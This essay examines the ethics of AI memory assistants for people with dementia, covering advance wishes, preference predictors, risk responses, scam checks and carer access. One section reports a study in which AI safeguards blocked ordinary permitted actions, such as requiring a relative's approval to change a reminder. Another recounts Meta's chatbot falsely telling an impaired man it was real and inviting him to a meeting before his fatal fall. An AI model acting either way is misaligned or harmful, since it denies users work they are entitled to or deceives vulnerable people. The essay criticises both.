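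The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser starts from the person's present interests. A decision made today can improve Ruth's present and future but not her past. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that others should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. She adds in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) that people are bad at predicting how they will feel and often overestimate how much an illness will reduce their well-being. Interviews reported in *Relating to the end of life through advance care planning* support this worry, since several people with dementia pictured their future selves as helpless and insignificant.

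In *Diet, Changing Desires, and Dementia*, Davies recalls Dresser's example of a woman whose religion or philosophy taught her to value physical pain. She now has dementia, has forgotten the teaching, and is frightened and in pain. Withholding pain relief for the sake of her old beliefs would be cruel.

But Davies shows that diet differs from pain relief. A vegetarian meal does no harm to someone who enjoys it. Carers also usually discover a new taste for meat only because they have served some, which they had no good reason to do. So keeping to Ruth's old commitment does her little harm until she starts to mind, but it does real harm once she pushes her plate away every evening, as Oscar did.

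Dresser's position does not easily account for losses that the person doesn't notice. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, describes Mr Amato, who walks half-undressed around his care home. The staff don't intervene because it doesn't bother him, but he used to think privacy essential to a dignified life. Most people would feel that something is wrong with leaving him like that, which is hard to explain if only his present concerns count.

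Some philosophers avoid the conflict by arguing that severe dementia turns someone into a different person, whom the earlier one has no right to command. Dworkin concedes that many of his conclusions would fail if this were true. This argument helps little in Ruth's case, because she still knows her daughter and is plainly the same person.

### Whether she can still value things

*Respecting the Margins of Agency* (Jaworska, 1999) accepts much of Dworkin's reasoning but denies that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the abilities to hold values and to act on them, and Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second while leaving the first. *The problem of value change* (Sergeant, 2024) retells Jaworska's example of a woman who could not name the day of the week or find her way to the bathroom, yet wanted to volunteer for research to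 help her "fellow man". For Jaworska, valuing something means thinking it would be a mistake to stop caring about it and being able to give some reason why. Someone who can still do this keeps authority over her life, and others should help her with remembering and planning, which is close to what a memory assistant is meant to do.

Ruth probably wants bacon without valuing it in this sense. But she may value eating with her friends, as the woman in the Swedish study seems to have done. If so, respecting what she values means getting her to a shared lunch, and the bacon matters less.

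Hirsch (2023), in *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents*, develops this into a duty to help. Marginal agents are people, such as young children and those in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease, who fall short of the usual conditions for autonomy but still show traces of it. Hirsch looks for these traces in "carings", lasting emotional attachments that organise a person's feelings and plans. Her example is Martha, a 75-year-old who reacts angrily when staff keep her out of research projects. Martha can't give informed consent, register for a study or find the right room. Hirsch argues that if autonomy is valuable for its own sake, it is valuable in this rudimentary form too, so others should register Martha and take her to the room when her health allows. She rejects the view that earlier autonomy counts for more than what remains.

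This duty is demanding, and its boundary is vague because Hirsch does not specify how long an attachment must last to count as a caring. Three requests for bacon in a week are therefore hard to classify. Less demanding arguments may be enough to support respecting present choices about food. *Advance decisions in dementia* defends some right to choose in the present because choosing gives a sense of liberty. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* gives the example of a resident choosing her lunch, a choice that matters in itself and tends to make her life better.

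In later work, Jaworska lowered the threshold for putting a person's present wishes ahead of earlier ones from valuing to caring. Franklin-Hall imagines Ms Bell, who always wanted her heirlooms to stay in the family but now gives them happily to neighbours. At 85 she still cares about making people happy, so on Jaworska's view her old wish about the heirlooms counts for nothing. If by 88 she no longer cares about anything, the old wish counts again. It seems odd that its importance should vanish and return because her attitude to other things changes.

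### Losing a value and changing one's mind

The ethicist Karin Jongsma argues that an athlete who can no longer run may choose to build his life around something else, but a person with dementia doesn't choose what to forget. She therefore would not let the values that happen to survive override earlier ones. Sergeant replies that people choose few of their values anyway, since most come from parents, schooling and chance, and that what matters is whether the person affirms them now. He gives the example of Carl, who cared for a grandmother with dementia and asked not to have his life prolonged if he ever stopped recognising his family. A car crash wipes out his memories of her. When his doctor reminds him of his request, Carl no longer agrees with it, and Sergeant thinks the doctor clearly should follow Carl's new preference.

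It does seem clear, but possibly because Carl can still reason about the old request. Franklin-Hall uses this ability as the test. If a person can understand why she once held a value, she is answerable for having dropped it, and her present view replaces the old one. If the disease has taken away that understanding, she has not revised the value, and it remains one of her interests. Others then have to weigh it against her present concerns, which also count.

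A memory assistant can help apply this test because it has a record of Ruth's reasons. On a good morning, her daughter could read Ruth her own words about the abattoir and ask what she thinks of them now. If Ruth says, "I know, but I've done my bit, and I'd like some bacon," she has changed her mind, as she is entitled to do. If the words mean nothing to her, her earlier vegetarianism still carries some weight. Franklin-Hall suggests imagining what Ruth would have asked for just before her illness, if she could have seen her present self and known she would soon be in that position. This is a good question for her daughter to consider, though a relative who dislikes meat may settle on the answer she hoped for.

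Reading Ruth her old words could also pressure her. Vegetarian for Life describes Mrs F, whose husband reminded her of her earlier wishes while her carers did not, and asks whether such reminders are helpful or coercive. Reminding Ruth once, with both options open, gives her information. But if the assistant recites the abattoir speech every time she orders bacon, it is nagging, and she may give in because she treats the assistant as her memory. Daniel can weigh his old reasons in a few minutes, so a reminder is nearly always welcome and his latest decision stands.

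### The record as evidence of will and preferences

The UN Committee's alternative to best interests, the "best interpretation of will and preferences", applies only when nobody can establish what a person wants. As long as Ruth can express a wish with support, that wish comes first, so an assistant following the Committee strictly would probably order the bacon. The standard matters more later, when her wishes are harder to establish because she asks for bacon at six o'clock and cries when it arrives.

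The Committee does not explain how to weigh an old statement against a new one. On one influential reading, "will" means a person's settled values and "preferences" means what she wants at the moment. Ruth's will would then be to avoid meat and her preference to eat it, and the best interpretation is the one that makes most sense of both. Substituted judgment, the older legal standard, is instead based on what Ruth would choose if she had capacity. Because the best interpretation concerns Ruth as she is now, if she pushes a plate away, that also counts as evidence of her wishes.

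Her assistant could supply much of the evidence, provided that the people reading it know how each entry came about.

| What the record holds | What it supports | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A remark from 2027: "I saw an abattoir once and that was that" | A moral conviction, with a reason | She wasn't thinking about dementia |
| Five years of vegetarian orders | A habit | The assistant repeated last week's list unless she objected |
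| Her daughter's note that Ruth wanted "what everyone's having" at the lunch club | A wish to join in | She may not have known it was meat |
| Three requests for bacon in one week | A present preference | All came in the evening, after the same television advertisement |

An assistant that reduces such entries to a single profile has to weight them, and the weighting can decide which wishes prevail. Suppose it holds 40 remarks by Ruth against eating meat, on average four years old, and 6 new requests for it. A simple count favours her earlier wishes by 40 to 6. If the software halves an entry's weight every two years, the old remarks count as 10 and still outweigh the new requests. If it halves the weight every year, they count as 2.5 and no longer do. An engineer may have chosen that rate to keep addresses up to date. The common rule that later memories replace earlier ones is more drastic,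 because it removes all record of her vegetarianism.

The assistant would do better to give Ruth's daughter the dated entries without judging which wishes should prevail. Her daughter should add what the microphone cannot pick up, because Ruth will speak less as her illness advances, and a record of her words will be weighted more and more toward her earlier self.

### Binding a future self

Ruth could have tried to settle the matter in advance with an instruction such as "Never order me meat, whatever I say later." This is a self-binding arrangement, or Ulysses contract, named after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. People who have manic episodes sometimes make one while well, asking doctors to treat them during the next episode even if they refuse.

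Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs with a clear head, Dworkin would give him the blood, because the plea is a fresh exercise of autonomy. If an accident has temporarily deranged him and he will be appalled when he recovers, Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. The difference is that the deranged man lacks the capacity to cancel his earlier decision. Expected regret can't explain it, because Dworkin would accept the clear-headed plea even if he were sure the man would regret it the next day.

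The argument is more persuasive for the Witness than for Ruth. He will recover, as will most people after a manic episode, and they can then judge whether the arrangement served them and cancel it if it did not. Ruth will never be able to do this. Somebody would also have to enforce her earlier instruction against her present wishes, which might require force if the matter were more serious than bacon.

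The law reflects some of these doubts. In England, an advance refusal is binding only if it concerns medical treatment, and it stops being binding if the person later does something clearly inconsistent with it. Ruth's ban on meat would count only as evidence of her wishes. The UN Committee supports advance planning but wants the person to specify when a directive takes effect and when it ends, rather than have this depend on an assessor deciding that she has lost capacity.

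Software makes self-binding easy to set up but rigid. A husband who had promised to keep Ruth vegetarian could relent when he saw her in tears, but a blocked product category will stay blocked. A softer instruction is safer, such as Vegetarian for Life's suggested request that carers "please consider providing me with mock meat products in their place". Ruth might add that nobody should pass these off as real bacon, and that she can have the real thing if she still wants it after talking to her daughter. According to *Shifting identities*, the philosopher Andrea Lavazza thought a directive from Oscar would most likely have changed the decision about his meatballs. Lavazza (2018), in *Of Meatballs, Autonomy, and Human Dignity*, nevertheless stresses the limits of honouring such instructions as well as their value.

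### Predicting what she would choose

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that most people leave no instructions, and that those that exist often fail to cover the situation that arises. Relatives then have to guess, and a review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) found that they guess wrong about a third of the time. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes a statistical remedy that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and treatment wishes, and a model would then estimate what a patient of a given age, religion, education and so on would probably want. Critics objected that this relies on facts about similar people rather than the patient's own reasons.

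In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a predictor, the P4, that learns from the individual. Developers would fine-tune a large language model, which means continuing its training on one person's material, such as messages, social media posts and past treatment decisions. Usually, the model predicts each next word in a passage, and the software adjusts it to make the person's actual words more probable. A doctor or relative could then describe a medical situation and its options, and the P4 would output the option the person would probably choose. A memory assistant's record would provide unusually rich training material for the P4.

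*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) raises a dilemma that could arise for Ruth. If she has clearly stated her views on feeding tubes, her daughter can read them. If she hasn't, the model has to extrapolate from her remarks about other things. One possible reply is that a model can find a pattern across five years of transcripts that no relative has time to read. But it can also produce a fluent reason that Ruth never held, in a style her daughter recognises. People also present themselves selectively online, and few would expect their private messages to be used as evidence about their medical care.

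Earp and colleagues want to relieve relatives who agonise over being solely responsible. This is a humane aim, though a relative could come to use the machine to avoid responsibility. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), by the P4's proposers, reviews the published criticisms, concedes that some have weight, and concludes that they do not justify abandoning the idea.

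Its proponents still describe the P4 as something that might be built, and no published test appears to have compared a complete one with relatives' guesses about people with dementia. High overall accuracy would prove little. Suppose 80 of 100 people like Ruth would refuse resuscitation in advanced dementia. A program that printed "refuse" for everyone would be right 80% of the time, more often than the relatives, but wrong about all 20 people who would accept it. A fair test would report accuracy for those 20 separately. It would also repeat the questions some months later, because the consistency of people's own answers limits how accurately a model can predict them.

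Even a perfect prediction of what a patient would choose would not authorise anyone to act on it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should carry out that decision. A personalised patient preference predictor (P4) addresses only the factual question. Similarly, a friend who is certain that Ruth would lend her the car still needs Ruth's permission to take it.

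The P4 is also designed to follow the earlier Ruth's wishes, because its purpose is to match care to the values a patient held when last autonomous. If the developers trained it on her messages up to age 74, it would predict that she would choose vegetarian food, but if they included the past year, it might predict that she would choose bacon. Dworkin would favour her earlier vegetarianism, but he would not accept the prediction as precedent autonomy either. He treats speculation about what someone would have chosen as evidence of her interests at most, because she never made the choice.

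### A rule for small, repeated and grave decisions

Each of these positions is convincing for some decisions but not all. Which one should guide Ruth's family depends largely on how easily they could undo a mistake.

| Decision | Example | What to follow | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Bacon on Tuesday | Her present request, after checking what she means | Dresser, on how life feels to her now |
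| Repeated | Meat in every weekly order | What she still cares about, keeping to the old value where she is equally content | Jaworska and Hirsch, on present values and carings; Franklin-Hall, on old values that she has not revised |
| Grave | Refusing treatment for pneumonia | An earlier decision, if she made it for this situation and following it would not make her suffer now | Dworkin, on actual past decisions; Dresser, on their limits |

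So the assistant can order the bacon on Tuesday. If Ruth asks again the next week and the week after, the requests amount to a change in how she lives, and her daughter should talk to her about it. They may find that Ruth is happy with vegetarian food at home and wants meat only at the lunch club, which would honour most of both her earlier and present wishes.

For a serious decision, the assistant should give the dated entries to whoever has legal authority, and should not make the decision or predict what the person would choose. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it is usually wiser to choose the option that leaves the other open. In Ruth's case, a doctor would treat this pneumonia and the family would discuss whether to treat the next one. Dworkin could fairly object that this favours Ruth's present wishes, because nobody can undo months spent in a condition she dreaded. But she can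 still enjoy those months, and mistakenly refusing treatment would deprive her of them.

The assistant can handle Ruth's plea about Tom in a similar way. It can easily respect her present wish not to hear about his death, but it should still not tell her that he is coming home, because she ruled that out at 74 with exactly this situation in mind.

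## Deciding when to prompt, pause, refuse or call for help

Acting on some of Ruth's wishes could do her serious harm. At 79 she may put on her coat at eleven at night to meet Tom at the station, or ask the assistant to send £900 to a man who rang about her roof. The assistant could do nothing, remind her of something, explain a risk, ask her to confirm, make her wait, refuse, or alert someone. The right choice depends on how severe and likely the harm is, whether anyone could undo it, whether Ruth can make this particular decision, and what she agreed to beforehand.

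A general-purpose assistant could send the £900. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. They became available on the $20-a-month subscription and in the United Kingdom in December 2026, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

### Dignity of risk

Dignity of risk is the principle that people with disabilities have the same right as other people to take reasonable risks. Its classic statement is *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses a term that was standard then and is offensive now. Robert Perske ran an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha and had toured services in Denmark and Sweden. In Stockholm, youth clubs took members to an unfamiliar part of the city and expected them to find their own way home.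 In a workshop in Örebro, deaf young men with intellectual disabilities worked on heavy lathes. Because they could not hear when a machine was about to break, the foreman taught them to watch for it.

The foreman replaced the warning they could not hear and let them do the job, and a good memory assistant would do roughly the same. Perske argued that shielding people from ordinary risks harms their development and their sense of dignity, and that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". His evidence was what he saw on the tour, and he gives no accident figures. The argument about development fits Daniel better than Ruth, since Daniel may learn from getting lost and Ruth probably won't. But Ruth has less time, and *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (2010), the British health department's guidance on risk and dementia, points out that someone may have only one more chance to do an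 activity they miss.

Too much caution causes harm that often goes unrecorded. *Community-engaged intervention mapping for developing the DIGNITY program*, which concerns nursing homes, counts lost confidence, autonomy and friendships as harms alongside physical injury. In *The impact of combined age-related vision loss and dementia*, an occupational therapist describes staff putting residents who could walk into wheelchairs because it was safer for the nursing home. Designers are likely to make the same mistake, because incident reports cover falls but not afternoons spent indoors. An engineer who adjusts an assistant to reduce incidents will make it more and more restrictive without seeing the harm this causes.

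### The argument from protection

Paternalism means interfering with someone against their will for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains a moderate version, soft paternalism, using John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If a bystander cannot make him understand that it is unsafe, a soft paternalist would let the bystander hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would require the bystander to let go, but a hard paternalist would sometimes allow the bystander to keep holding him back.

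A related distinction is between mistakes about facts and mistakes about values. On this view, others may restrain a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float, but not one who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important. The distinction suits memory loss, which often leaves people wrong about facts. Ruth goes to the station because she wrongly believes Tom is alive. If she went out at the same hour because she likes the night air, she would not be mistaken about anything, and the assistant would have much less reason to interfere.

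But a relative can describe almost any unwelcome choice as a factual mistake. If Ruth gives money to a cousin who never repays it, her daughter may feel that Ruth can't understand what the cousin is like. The assistant should therefore interrupt only about a specific fact that Ruth could check, such as the time of night or whether there is a roofing firm at the address on the invoice.

Mill's example also works only if one warning is enough. Daniel might hear about the bridge, decide to cross, and forget the warning before he reaches the bridge. Repeating the warning every time he crosses would madden him, but he would be uninformed without it. When he has made an informed decision about a risk he takes regularly, the assistant could keep a dated note of the decision, show it to him if he asks, and raise the risk again only if it changes.

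People can also agree to interference in advance. While Ruth is well, we can ask her directly what she would agree to, rather than asking what reasonable people would agree to, as philosophers usually do. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* describes a woman with dementia who takes out only £20 at a time and lets her daughter check her bank statements. She dislikes the arrangement but prefers it to losing control of her money.

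The case for protecting someone is strongest when the danger is grave and other people share it. In *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, a carer describes how her husband had walked alone in a nearby park for two years before she saw him step onto a pedestrian crossing without giving the cars time to stop, and a cyclist fell off his bike. She could not let him go out alone after that. Dignity of risk gave him a claim to take reasonable risks with his own safety, but not with the cyclist's. The guidance also accepts that failing to restrain someone can sometimes amount to neglect.

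### Seven responses and what justifies them

The table applies these arguments to a memory assistant. The conditions are a proposal, and no trial has tested them.

| Response | Example | Severity, likelihood and reversibility | Capacity and prior agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Ruth has cake for supper | The harm is slight, or she can easily put it right | She may choose unwisely, and needs nobody's agreement |
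| Remind | "Your lunch club is at twelve" | She may well forget, and would mind if she did | She wanted this kind of reminder and can stop it |
| Explain a risk | "You told me you took that tablet at eight" | Moderate harm is plausible, and she may lack a fact | She can use the fact once she has it |
| Ask for confirmation | "This orders twelve pints of milk. Is that what you want?" | A slip is plausible, and undoing it would be a nuisance | She can recognise what she meant to do |
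| Delay | Holding a large payment to a stranger until morning | Serious harm is plausible and hard to undo, and waiting costs little | She agreed to the wait, or may be better able to decide later |
| Refuse | Declining to read her bank password to a caller | Grave harm is likely, and nobody could reverse it | She set this limit herself, or cannot make this decision even with help |
| Alert someone | Ringing her daughter when she goes out on a freezing night | Grave harm may come soon, and she cannot prevent it alone | She agreed to such alerts, or it is an emergency |

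Multiplying severity by likelihood is not enough to choose a response. A 10% chance of losing £20 and a 0.1% chance of losing £2,000 both have an expected loss of £2. Ruth could manage the first loss, but the second might take her savings for the winter, so a short wait is more reasonable when she risks the second. Whether a mistake can be undone also matters. If the assistant orders too much milk, her daughter can take some home.

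The usual calculation also omits how much the activity means to the person. The British guidance adds this with a grid that sets three levels of risk against three levels of contribution to quality of life. When both are high, carers should keep the activity going and do all they can to make it safer. When the risk is high and the activity means little to the person, they should stop it and find an alternative. The guidance is mainly for people who have trouble making decisions even with support, so it doesn't justify forbidding Ruth a risk she understands, even if the activity means little to her. An assistant also can't take account of what an evening walk means to her unless someone has told it.

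The guidance recommends trying to make an activity safer before changing it. One person who loved cooking had left the cooker on and burnt a pan. The plan was to fit a gas shut-off valve and a heat sensor, and to discuss a microwave or delivered meals only if the trouble continued. Another person went out at night without realising the time and woke the neighbours. The first step was to put a clock and a sign by the door. Monitoring then showed that the person dozed for much of the day, so the plan added daytime activities and a call from a daughter at bedtime. An assistant that only raised an alarm each night would not have addressed the cause of the night-time outings.

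Refusing to help someone is also different from stopping them. If the assistant won't buy Ruth a train ticket, she can still buy one at the station, but an assistant that controls the front door could keep her in. Locking her in is a form of restraint and may require legal authorisation in England, so a product shouldn't do it by default. The assistant should also tell Ruth when it has refused. If it lets her believe that a payment to a roofer has gone through, she may spend the week waiting for the roofer to come.

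The assistant doesn't have to work through the list in order. If the kitchen is on fire, it should call for help immediately. An alert may restrict Ruth's movements less than a refusal but intrude more on her privacy. There should be a separate agreement about who receives the alert and what they see. It should also name a second person to call in case her daughter doesn't answer.

The assistant cannot carry out the capacity test itself, but it can follow what Ruth and the people around her have settled for each kind of decision. A slow or muddled reply on its own may only mean that she is tired. Daniel's usual problem is a missing fact, so explaining the risk will often be enough. Ruth may be unable to use an explanation in the evening that she would follow easily at breakfast, which is a reason to delay rather than refuse.

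### What people with cognitive impairment made of such limits

In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who had encountered AI systems with built-in protections. The systems included medical question-answering assistants, health apps, cognitive training tools and companion chatbots. The impairment was mild in 22 people, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. The researchers interviewed 31 of the 45 directly, for 35 to 55 minutes each. A relative or doctor represented the other 14, including all 11 with severe impairment.

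From these accounts the researchers identified five mechanisms.

- AI capability constraint limits what a system will answer. A 67-year-old man who asked whether his dizziness was serious got a range of possibilities and advice to contact a doctor.
- Human oversight embedding brings in another person before the user can act. One system told a man to show its answer to his daughter and not to decide by himself.
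- Cognitive engagement maintenance makes the user do some of the thinking. When a man could not find his medicine, the system asked whether he had opened a particular drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered.
- Human–AI relationship regulation limits how long or how intimately people talk to the system. One man joked that his chatbot pushed him away.
- Risk transparency and control covers warnings, recording notices and permission settings. One woman saw a warning that she should leave a matter to her family. She didn't fully understand it but stopped anyway.

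The clearest example of excessive oversight involved a 60-year-old man with mild impairment who wanted to change the time of a reminder. He expected to press a button, but the system required a relative's confirmation and then a second person's face scan, and he could not make the change. Meng and colleagues suggest that such a check lets people safely continue an activity they would struggle to complete alone. That may be true for some users and some medicines, but anyone can change a reminder back. Under the conditions in the table, asking him to confirm the new time would normally have been enough.

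Almost all the participants with mild impairment, and many with moderate impairment, described such conflicts. The man with the reminder said the constant care suffocated him. A 66-year-old woman complained that the protections had become a burden, because tasks she could do by herself now took many steps and involved other people. The man who had asked about his dizziness trusted the system more because it did not claim to have a diagnosis, but he resented its advice to consult his family about things he could decide: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." His two reactions suggest that an assistant should adjust its caution to the decision as well as to the user's diagnosis.

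Conflict was much less visible among people with severe impairment, but Meng and colleagues do not conclude that it had gone away. These people used the systems less often and for simpler purposes, and carers did much of the reading and choosing for them. Some may also have lost the ability to notice a restriction or object to it. One carer reported that a woman "just does whatever she's told" and showed no sign of finding the system troublesome. This could be contentment, resignation or something else. A man of 69 with moderate impairment said he would once have been angry at getting so little information, but now it was "just right for me".

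If a company measured its product by complaints, the product might therefore seem to improve as its users' dementia got worse. The company would learn more by asking people with mild impairment which decisions they want to keep making themselves. Meng and colleagues recommend letting users mark the decisions they consider themselves competent to make, which would have suited the man with the reminder.

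The study has important limits. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they compared different people at different stages and did not see anyone's attitude change. Participants with memory problems had to recall how they had used the systems, and the researchers had no usage logs to check their accounts against. Nobody with severe impairment spoke for themselves. The doctors who represented some of them had mostly seen them in clinics, while relatives had seen them at home. The researchers recruited all the participants through community health centres and hospitals in particular places, and families elsewhere may share decisions differently. The study did not measure harm, so it cannot show how many dangerous mistakes the checks prevented.

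### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

The opposite failure, too little protection, can be fatal. In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. He had never fully recovered his mental focus after a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

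He began talking on Facebook Messenger to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. In often garbled messages, he told it that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot flirted with him, said it had feelings for him and suggested that they meet. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it replied, "I'm REAL". It later gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

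On 25 March 2025 he packed to visit his friend and would not tell Linda who it was. She argued with him, put their daughter on the phone, took him on an errand and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not stop him from leaving but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He set off at 8:45 that evening. He fell near a car park while hurrying for the train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

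A notice at the top of the conversation said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the persona's name, close to a blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. Meta's internal rules did not bar chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing meetings. The company declined to comment on the death. Four months later, a Reuters reporter found that the same persona was still suggesting dates.

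Most obviously, the chatbot should have answered truthfully when he asked whether Billie was real. His daughter thinks the truth would probably have put him off the journey. The chatbot should also have refused to issue an invitation or invent an address for any user. When he mentioned his stroke and confusion, it should have stopped flirting and said plainly that it was a computer program and that nobody would be waiting for him. It could then have suggested that he show the conversation to his wife.

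It is less clear that an automatic alert would have helped. His family already knew he was leaving, and they tried delay, distraction and tracking, which is much of what a protective assistant could have done. They did not know that the friend was a chatbot. An alert containing that fact might have been useful, but only if he had believed it, and sending it would have disclosed a private conversation.

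Respect for dignity of risk does not excuse what happened. A man of 76 is entitled to take a night train to meet a woman his family has never heard of, even if they think him foolish. But Wongbandue had doubts, and when he asked the crucial question, the chatbot gave him a false answer. Both a soft paternalist and a defender of his freedom would have wanted him to know the truth before he left.

### Purchases and scams

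Ruth's £900 payment raises the same problem in a form assistants will meet more often. Members of Alzheimer Europe's working groups of people with dementia and carers warn that people in the early stages of dementia may be especially exposed to fraud, because they still act independently and may not recognise their own vulnerability. They mention AI-driven scams and calls that appear to come from familiar numbers. One member asked others not to let people take advantage of them, but also not to wrap them in cotton wool.

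Companies have relied heavily on confirmation to make purchases safe. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes an earlier agent that asked for confirmation before critical actions and refused some high-risk tasks. When ChatGPT began offering purchases, users had to agree to each step, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). Dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

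Confirmation works well when the agent has misunderstood its instructions, because the user can see that it is about to buy the wrong thing, but less well when someone has deceived the user. If Ruth wrongly believes that the caller mended her roof, she will approve the payment. She may also reject a payment she owes because she has forgotten the work.

An assistant could look for suspicious payments itself. ChatGPT can already connect to accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions and answer questions about unusual spending, according to Gulf News' *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*. Suppose a check flags 95% of scams (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of legitimate payments (its specificity), and that one payment in 200 is a scam. These figures are invented, but scams are rare enough among ordinary payments to make the example realistic.

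Among 200 payments, the check flags an average of 0.95 scams (1 × 0.95) and 9.95 legitimate payments (199 × 0.05). If the assistant blocks everything the check flags, it therefore stops about one scam and ten legitimate payments. The chance that a flagged payment is a scam is

0.95 / (0.95 + 9.95) ≈ 8.7%.

A check that is "95% accurate" is therefore wrong about more than nine in ten of the payments it flags, because legitimate payments far outnumber the others.

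The assistant could instead ask Ruth to confirm each flagged payment. Suppose she approves nine in ten of the legitimate ones and cancels half the scams.

| Response to a flagged payment | Scams stopped | Scams that go through | Legitimate payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block it | 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.95 |
| Ask Ruth to confirm it | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.0 |

Blocking stops about 0.48 more scams but also about nine more legitimate payments, or roughly 19 for each extra scam. Blocking is therefore the better policy only if a successful scam does more than about 19 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked payment. That is almost certainly not the case for a £12 purchase but might be for a £900 transfer, although a blocked payment can also do real harm if it leaves Ruth without heating oil or humiliates her at a till.

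The comparison depends heavily on how many scams Ruth would cancel. A scammer can stay on the phone and tell her which button to press, and she may get used to approving everything because about ten of every eleven warnings are false alarms. If she cancelled only one scam in ten, blocking would stop about ten extra legitimate payments for each extra scam it stopped, and the case for blocking would be much stronger.

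It would help to ask the woman "Who asked you for this money?" because her answer may show that she has never met the man she would be paying, whereas "Do you want to send £900?" invites a yes. The assistant could also tell her that it has no record of anyone working on her roof, or that it wasn't recording that day.

Checking fewer payments would help more. Suppose only 40 of the 200 go to someone Ruth has never paid before, and the scam is one of them. If the assistant checks only these, it still flags 0.95 scams on average but just 1.95 legitimate payments (39 × 0.05), so about one warning in three is genuine, even though the check itself is no more accurate. In practice, it might do worse on new payees, because they all look a little unusual, and it would miss a fraudster Ruth had already paid.

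Because there are so few warnings, it is practical to delay the payments that trigger them. If Ruth makes 200 payments a year, the assistant would hold about three until the next morning. She could then review each one when she is at her best, ring the firm on a number from an old invoice, or ask her daughter. The delay would make it harder for a caller to pressure her into paying that night, and an honest roofer would usually lose nothing by waiting.

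Ruth could agree to this rule in advance and set aside some money, perhaps £30 a week, that she can spend without questions from the assistant. She would be as free as anyone else to waste it on raffle tickets or lend it to the cousin who never repays her.

If Ruth still wants to send the £900 the next morning, after the assistant has explained its doubts, the assistant should send it unless someone has good reason to think she cannot make the decision. A hard paternalist would object, and the objection is stronger if the payment would take most of her savings. In that case the assistant could reasonably decline and tell her so. She could still go to the bank, where someone can talk to her and find out whether she understands what she is about to do.

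## Sharing access with family and carers

Most of these protections depend on another person. Ruth's daughter can check a payment in the morning, or ring when Ruth goes out on a freezing night, only if the assistant passes information to her, which makes it a surveillance device as well as an aid. The microphone that picks up Dr Patel's instructions also picks up Ruth telling her friend that her daughter is bossy. With full access to the record, the daughter could search five years of conversations for her own name and find remarks she would otherwise have had to be in the room to hear.

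Families have good reasons for wanting access. A daughter who can check that her mother got home may worry and interfere less, and her mother may be able to go on living alone. But relatives who learn more about what happens at home may also decide sooner that living there is unsafe, as the ATTILA trial's results suggested.

### Four separate powers

A single "carer account" would combine four powers that are better kept separate: seeing the record, receiving alerts, changing settings and approving actions. A neighbour who gets the alert "Ruth is out and it's below freezing" doesn't need to read her conversations.

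Changing settings is the most dangerous power, because whoever holds it can use it to obtain the other three. A relative might reasonably adjust the volume or the time of a reminder. But as long as Ruth can decide who has access, with help if necessary, only she should be able to widen it. Once she can no longer decide, the decision should pass to someone with legal authority, and a different person should check how they use it. In England, Ruth could appoint one attorney for her money and another for her health and welfare. The first would not need to read about her medical appointments.

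The power to approve actions comes closest to substitute decision-making. If Ruth can buy nothing without her daughter's agreement, her daughter is deciding what Ruth buys. This power should cover only the kinds of action Ruth has named, and the power to delay an action is usually enough.

Each permission also needs an end date. Ruth's could expire at each three-monthly reading of her support agreement unless she renews them. Emergency alerts are an exception, because nobody might notice they had expired until she needed help. Daniel needs shorter periods. He may want his sister to check his payments this spring but not need this by autumn, and without an end date, neither of them may think to cancel the permission.

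The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has begun to consider how websites and apps could share control with a helper. Its *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (February 2026) is an early draft that neither W3C nor its members have endorsed, and some of its proposed features are only ideas for testing.

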